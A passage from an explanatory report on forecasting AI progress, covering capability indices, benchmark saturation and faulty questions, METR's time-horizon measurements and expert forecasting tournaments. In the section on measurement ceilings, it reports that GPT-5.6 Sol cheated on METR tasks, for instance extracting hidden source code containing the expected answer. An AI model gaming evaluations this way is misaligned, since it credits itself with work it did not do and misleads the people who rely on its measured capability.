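The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling model and a new one both took a hard test, the middling model links the other two. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. They left release dates and training compute out of the calculation, so they did not build in the upward trend they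 found.

Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, so researchers have to choose the scale's zero point and unit size. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its steepness to 1. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

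Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's public index, judging by the two models that define its scale. They also found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they applied the same procedure to artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

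Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record for each of four capability measures, then checked which curve best predicted the later part. For three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, with the line for reasoning models about two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. The fourth measure, from a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

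The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

In September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace of progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. It fitted the line for the faster pace to record scores up to 9 June 2026 and extended it to the end of the year. The line predicts that a record-setting model released on 3 September would score 165.3, with a 90 percent chance of a score between 162.0 and 170.8. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on that day, and Epoch AI later scored it at 167. The forecast succeeded, but this was only one test, less than three months after the last record used, and the interval is as wide as seven or eight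 months of progress. For 1 January 2027, the line predicts a score of 170.0, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.4.

Anyone who checks that forecast should use the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds models and benchmarks. Earlier scores can shift by a few points, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. In an older Epoch AI table, Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the September 2026 table, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

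### Can one number describe a model?

A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Similarly, the size of a step on the index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, so the finding that capability rises in a straight line is partly a product of the scale. The forecasts remain useful for predicting scores, but a rise of 14 points a year doesn't mean that models become more useful by an equal amount each year.

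The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that if somebody split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would count twice.

A single number can summarise a model's benchmark performance because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Krakauer found that one underlying factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Much of this could be because newer models are better at everything. Among models released at about the same time, the factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later figure comes from four models, so it is only weak evidence that one number is becoming less adequate.

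Ho and colleagues also found specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Forecasters predicting a single benchmark from the index should therefore check whether the leading developers are concentrating on that kind of task.

### A backtest of six methods

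Pimpale and colleagues, whose backtest also included forecasts from training compute, tested whether it helps to go through a general measure of capability. Their one-step methods fit an S-curve directly from a model's release date or training compute to its benchmark score. Their two-step methods first use a straight line to predict a general measure, then an S-curve to get from that measure to the benchmark. They tried two such measures:

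- PC-1 is a single number calculated from a model's scores on other benchmarks, chosen to capture as much as possible of the difference between models.
- Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer.

For the backtest, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They used each method to predict the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, in percentage points for models that were the best of their time.

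| | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step of going through Elo improved forecasts that started from the release date, but made forecasts that started from compute much worse. These comparisons are rough because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months.

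Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents for January 2026, almost a year ahead. They had Elo ratings for nearly all the leading models, but not the scores needed to calculate PC-1. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects; Cybench, a set of hacking exercises; and RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in AI and sets the expert baseline at 1.

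The paper gives separate forecasts for low elicitation, which assumes a simple harness, and high elicitation, which assumes the best publicly known one. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's simple harness and 62 percent in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
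| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

Anthropic reported 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was still about the best published score in January. The high forecast was about six points too high, which is less than the method's usual error in the backtest. The low forecast was probably much too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 77.2 percent in September 2025 with only a command line and a file editor, according to Anthropic. Pimpale and colleagues used a harness about as simple as that one, but Sonnet 4.5 could also reason at length before acting. They had warned that their method ignored this kind of improvement.

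Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of the Cybench exercises, 10 points above the high forecast, but the model had ten attempts at each. A fair comparison would need its success rate on the first attempt. The RE-Bench forecast is harder to check because METR, which created the benchmark, has since used the tasks mainly within a larger collection for measuring models' time horizons.

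The forecast dates were much less certain than the forecast scores. The best guess for reaching 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation was March 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for reaching the expert baseline on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores approach its maximum and it no longer separates the best models. Two recent benchmarks, FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems) and ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games), went from nearly impossible to nearly solved so fast that the first scores gave little warning. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the model's harness.

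| Benchmark | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| | July 2026 | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness) |

Epoch AI has declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score with OpenAI's own features was already close to the maximum, so it has room to improve only in the Standard harness.

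Odds are as unreliable near the top of a benchmark as they are near the bottom. FrontierMath Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and a model that solves 42 of them instead of 41 roughly doubles its odds, so a forecaster who took the odds literally would mistake one extra answer for a great advance.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and judged nearly half of them saturated, with older ones more likely to be. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the random error to be expected in that gap:

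saturation = e^(−(gap / expected error)²)

The result is close to 1 when the gap is mostly noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculated the expected error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. This choice can greatly change the result. If the top model scores 92 percent and the fifth 88 percent on a test with 400 questions, the formula gives 0.84, which they class as high saturation. Using the full 400 questions gives 0.03, which they class as low.

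Akhtar and colleagues found that the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little when they used the full number of questions, but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same class. Their evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore stronger than their estimate that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated. They also found that keeping test questions private gave little protection against saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive.

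### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Even before a benchmark saturates, its scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. Some questions have wrong answers in the answer key or are marked unfairly, which keeps good models from a perfect score. Models may also have seen questions in their training data, a problem called contamination, which can raise their scores without making them better at new problems.

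SWE-bench Verified had both faults. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

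This means about 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests. A model that failed those and solved every other problem would score about 84 percent, below the 87 percent that Pimpale and colleagues forecast for January 2026. Their S-curve assumed that a perfect model could reach 100 percent. A model could still pass a faulty test by reproducing a fix it had seen in training, so contamination could push scores past 84 percent. A rise in scores between 80 and 90 percent might therefore come from memorized fixes instead of better programming.

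In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42 percent of all the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The July 2025 score of 5 percent comes from the original set, and the September 2026 score of 97.6 percent comes from the corrected one. The corrections can't explain such a large rise, but when two scores are only a few points apart, a forecaster could easily mistake the effect of corrections for progress.

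### Linking an old benchmark to a new one

When a benchmark saturates, researchers often replace it with a harder version. A forecaster who wants to continue the old trend needs a rule for converting scores. Suppose the harder version divides every model's odds of a correct answer by four. An old score of 80 percent then becomes 50 percent, and an old score of 94 percent becomes 80 percent. A gain of 14 points on the old test is equivalent to a gain of 30 points on the new one, so someone who placed the two series end to end would see a sudden acceleration.

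Costa tried to find such a rule for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using the six systems in his sample that had scores on both. He fitted a line predicting MMLU-Pro scores from MMLU scores on several scales. A slope of 1 would mean that every system scores lower on MMLU-Pro by the same amount on that scale. The slope was 0.98 for the logarithm of the odds, 1.31 for ordinary percentages and 1.98 for the logarithm of the percentage.

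The first result suggests that the odds are the right scale, as in the invented example. But with only six systems, the true slope on that scale could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa estimates that detecting a slope that differed from 1 by 10 percent would take about 23 shared systems. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning than MMLU, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability. The makers of a new benchmark could help by running a range of older models on it, from weak to strong.

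A capability index links many benchmarks at once in this way, so a mistake about one pair matters less. But new benchmarks can still distort the index. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the newest ones' difficulty are too high, because nearly all the available scores are close to zero, where the curve is flat.

### What a score forecast says about real work

If a forecaster correctly predicts a score of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, people can expect a model to pass the tests on about 450 of the benchmark's 500 problems, in a similar harness and at a similar cost. This doesn't mean the model will do 90 percent of a programmer's job, because the benchmark covers only problems in existing programs that someone has already described.

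Scores on one benchmark may not predict performance on another test of similar work. Ho and colleagues used their index to predict METR's time horizons for models they had set aside, and it explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with 62 percent for the typical single benchmark. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than predicting the average time horizon for every model, although METR's tasks include a lot of programming. The index is therefore a better basis for general statements about progress than any one score, but it summarises tests, most of which are tidier than real work.

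A forecast about work needs a second relationship, between scores and results on the job. For example, a software company could give its programmers models that score 140, 150 and 160 on the index and measure how much time each model saves, after subtracting the time spent checking its code. It could then combine these measurements with a forecast of index scores to estimate future time savings. The estimate would apply only to that company's work and its way of using the models, and extending it to a model that scores 180 would be another extrapolation, from three data points.

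## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures AI models in human working time, because a benchmark score of 80 percent doesn't show how hard the tasks were. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. This scale has no maximum, so a forecaster can extend the trend past the point where an ordinary benchmark would saturate. AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not how long a model can work on its own.

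### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has six steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 ranged from about 1 second to 30 hours. They included picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
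2. Have skilled people do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task under these conditions, a researcher estimates its length.
3. Run each model about eight times on each task, in a harness. A program marks each attempt, and the researchers count it as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, fit an S-curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
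5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter measure.
6. Plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where

- t is the time a person needs for the task;
- h is the model's 50 percent time horizon;
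- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Setting the chance of success to 80 percent gives an 80 percent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 320 minutes and β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is 80 minutes, and the model should complete 84 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of 16-hour tasks.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measurements with 228 tasks. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves. The correction reduced recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The first five values in the table predate the correction.

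| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | No |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | No |
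| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not reliable | Yes |

### How much the fitting window matters

A long-range forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). If the horizon doubles every 218 days, models will reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1. That would take another 0.6 years (one more doubling) if o1's true horizon was half as long, and another 4.8 years if the doubling time is twice as long.

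The doubling time depends in turn on which models a forecaster includes. METR's January figures were 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the forecast is

horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days since release / doubling time)

| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for early September 2026 | Forecast for late November 2026 |
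|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | 92 hours |

After only a year, the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest. A long window includes models built with outdated methods, while a short one leaves very few models to fit. The new version contains only 11 models that set records when they came out.

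The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. Since 2024, it was 109 days on the older set of tasks and 89 days on the new one. The new set lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, so progress between them looked faster. Costa compared seven models measured on both sets and found that one doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series without adjusting for this will mistake part of the effect of changing the tasks for faster progress.

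The first new measurement was too imprecise to show which of the three doubling times was right. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The three doubling times would have given horizons of 7 to 10 hours by that date, all within the interval. In January 2026, weeks before the measurement, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take METR's exact figure literally.

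*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). If a work week means 40 hours, Astra's result is closest to the fastest trend, which gives 48 hours for its release in early September. The result is also at Cotra's 80th percentile.

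Forecasts based on shorter windows have so far done better than those based on the full record since 2019. But METR's update included much longer tasks than before, and the new tasks added in January had already changed the trend, so some of the rise could again come from the change in tasks.

### Is the curve already bending?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid (S-curve) to the data. The fitted curve placed the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, in the past, at 6 June 2025.

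*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, explains why METR does not fit a sigmoid to them. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so while growth shows no sign of slowing, tiny differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

The two sides also measure errors differently. Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, so a 20-minute error counts as much for GPT-4, whose horizon was only a few minutes, as for GPT-5. The latest models therefore largely determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. This is better for a quantity that has grown from seconds to hours, but it makes a recent slowdown harder to see.

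Later results count against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes in the data Ge and colleagues used, so the sigmoid's ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which they did not include, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the newer set of tasks.

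Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the ability an AI model gets from its basic training and one for reasoning. The first passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was expected to reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless developers find another breakthrough as important as reasoning. If the figures reported in November are right, growth continued past that point. They did not claim that a plateau was certain, and their more general warning still holds, because a good exponential fit to past AI models cannot rule out a slowdown among future ones.

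The trend could also become faster than exponential. An AI system that could do any task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon will have to grow faster than exponentially beforehand. Some models of AI timelines depend heavily on when this acceleration begins.

A more basic problem is that multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, allowing difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

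This could make recent progress look too fast, since the leading models of 2023 and 2024 were passing through the easy stretch. A rough check is to measure growth only after that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 60 minutes in February 2025 and Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days. That is longer than 89 days but much shorter than 196, and close to the figure reported in November. The estimate rests on only two models with wide intervals, but it suggests that the easy stretch does not explain all of the recent speed.

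### What is a 50 percent success rate worth?

A 50 percent success rate is too low for some work, such as accounting. METR (2026) acknowledges that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. In the invented example above, the model with a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes would have a 99 percent horizon of about three minutes.

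Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons but had doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 days for 50 percent horizons. If that continues, requiring more reliability makes the forecast date later but barely changes the forecast rate of growth. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. If the 80 percent horizon doubles every 131 days, a model that completes 12-hour tasks 80 percent of the time would arrive about 14 months after Opus 4.6.

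This calculation relies too heavily on the 80 percent horizon. METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers to each model's results, so failures on easy tasks can distort the estimate for hard ones. METR (2026) showed this by refitting the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit a few failures on very short tasks. As a result, the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, while the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record had improved.

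Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with faults in well under 1 percent of them. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would appear to be zero.

Tasks at a model's 50 percent horizon can differ widely in how often the model completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can identify the first group in advance can rely on the model for those tasks. If checking an answer is quick, even a model that fails half the time may save work. The 50 percent horizon is therefore more informative about programming, where tests can catch many mistakes, than about work where a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

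### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a program can mark the result, and nobody else is involved. Kwa and colleagues rated many of the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation or a need for real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

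For tasks of the same length, each extra kind of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success rates improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which is some evidence that the trend applies to messier work, with a delay. The evidence is weaker for work like writing a research paper, because none of METR's tasks is that messy.

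Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, some of which have less reliable data. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too. Even within software, the time a task takes people does not always predict whether a model can complete it. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no relationship between price and a model's chance of completing the job, and METR does not know why.

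In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the problem affects estimates of how fast task length is growing, as well as estimates of the length itself. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them.

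If Naam is right, this is a more serious objection than a constant gap between tests and real work, which would only postpone the forecast. But company data have a selection problem too, since employees may give better models harder and vaguer assignments, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved. Four months is also a short time over which to measure a trend. A fairer test would give successive models the same sample of real assignments and have the people who set those assignments judge the results. METR's November update gives Naam's argument some support, since Faisal reports that models still did worse than people on open-ended work that required judgement.

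### How far to trust the human times

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software. One took the person who maintained the software 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Overall, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, because they were skilled programmers but did not know the software. The AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to longer tasks, which nobody has tested, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to work that would take an experienced insider one to three hours.

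Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. The sample is smallest for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January version that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the others take.

Timings and estimates of task length are both imprecise. METR's analysis suggests that 80 percent of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the tasks that look longest are often ones whose measured length is too high. Correcting for this would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by perhaps 25 to 40 percent, though METR is very unsure of the figure. A bias in the other direction may make the recorded times too short, because METR times only successful attempts and people often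 fail at long tasks.

METR argues that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times hardly affect the doubling time. This is convincing for the trend since 2019, but less so for the apparent acceleration since 2024, which depends on long tasks, most of which METR has not timed. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently double the true times, recent models have improved less than they seem to have.

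### The ceiling on measurement

Timing the tasks perfectly would not make up for a shortage of long ones. None of the tasks in the version of the task set METR used for most of 2026 took longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model completes nearly all the available tasks, there is almost no data to determine the upper part of its curve.

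A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench's public research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed the problem more dramatically. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

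| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure makes more sense for someone who wants the work done properly, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks.

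METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge a model, but forecasters cannot use a measurement to confirm the trend if testers relied on the trend to interpret it.

### A partial check from hacking tasks

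Most of the published evidence on time horizons comes from METR. Costa counted 71 quantitative findings in his audit of AI progress, and 52 of them came from METR's January version. Those 52 findings share the same tasks, human completion times and scoring rules, so a mistake in any of these could affect them all.

The UK AI Security Institute's series on computer hacking provides a partial check, because a different organisation runs the tests. It also measures tasks by the time skilled people need, but sets the horizon at 80 percent reliability. Giving the best models 20 times as many tokens lengthened their horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. The larger token budget also made the trend about 60 percent steeper. For example, a horizon that doubled every eight months with the smaller budget would double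 every five months with the larger one.

The hacking series therefore supports METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing quickly, but it also suggests that a doubling time means little without the token budget used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues gave their models enough tokens for success rates to level off, which reduces this problem as long as METR keeps raising the limit for newer models. The hacking series does not show whether the finding holds for other kinds of work, because hacking resembles METR's own tasks in that a program can often check immediately whether an attempt has succeeded.

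## Forecasting by expert and crowd judgement

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend still has to decide which models to include and how likely a slowdown is. METR's doubling times of 89 and 196 days come from the same chart, and the chart can't show which will hold. One way to decide is to ask many people for probabilities and combine their answers. People can also consider factors that trend lines leave out, such as whether a company will publish a result.

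### How researchers collect and combine forecasts

There are several ways to collect people's forecasts:

- In a survey, researchers ask each person for a probability, a date or a range, and usually report the median. Respondents may never find out how accurate they were.
- In a forecasting tournament, organisers score everyone's answers after the events. Participants can often read one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts.
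- On a platform such as Metaculus, a question stays open until its outcome is clear, and visitors see a running combination of the users' forecasts.
- In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents suggests that traders consider the event about 60 percent likely, and anyone who disagrees can bet against them.

The method of combining forecasts can matter a lot. If five people give probabilities of 5, 10, 10, 20 and 80 percent, the median is 10 percent and the mean is 25 percent. The median limits the influence of the person who said 80 percent, which helps if that person misread the question but hurts if they know something the others don't.

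Experts disagreed widely in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. But a quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

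### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

This rule rewards people for giving the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60 percent likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If they said 100 percent instead, they would expect a worse score of 0.40.

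A Brier score means little unless it is compared with other scores on the same questions. Anyone can score close to zero on a list of unlikely disasters by answering 1 percent every time. When forecasters answer different questions, researchers must estimate how hard each question was and adjust for it, which adds uncertainty.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from the prediction platform Hypermind. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then about 7 percent. Forecasters expected it to reach about 13 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50 percent. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they expected 57 percent, and the best model scored 67.5 percent.

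The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer by the time of the analysis. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what actually happened:

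| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, close to the worst possible score of 1.

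The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they did not underestimate every technology.

The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not outperform a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen.

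### The AI Digest survey of 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters who followed AI closely had learned to expect fast progress. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering, expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
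| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

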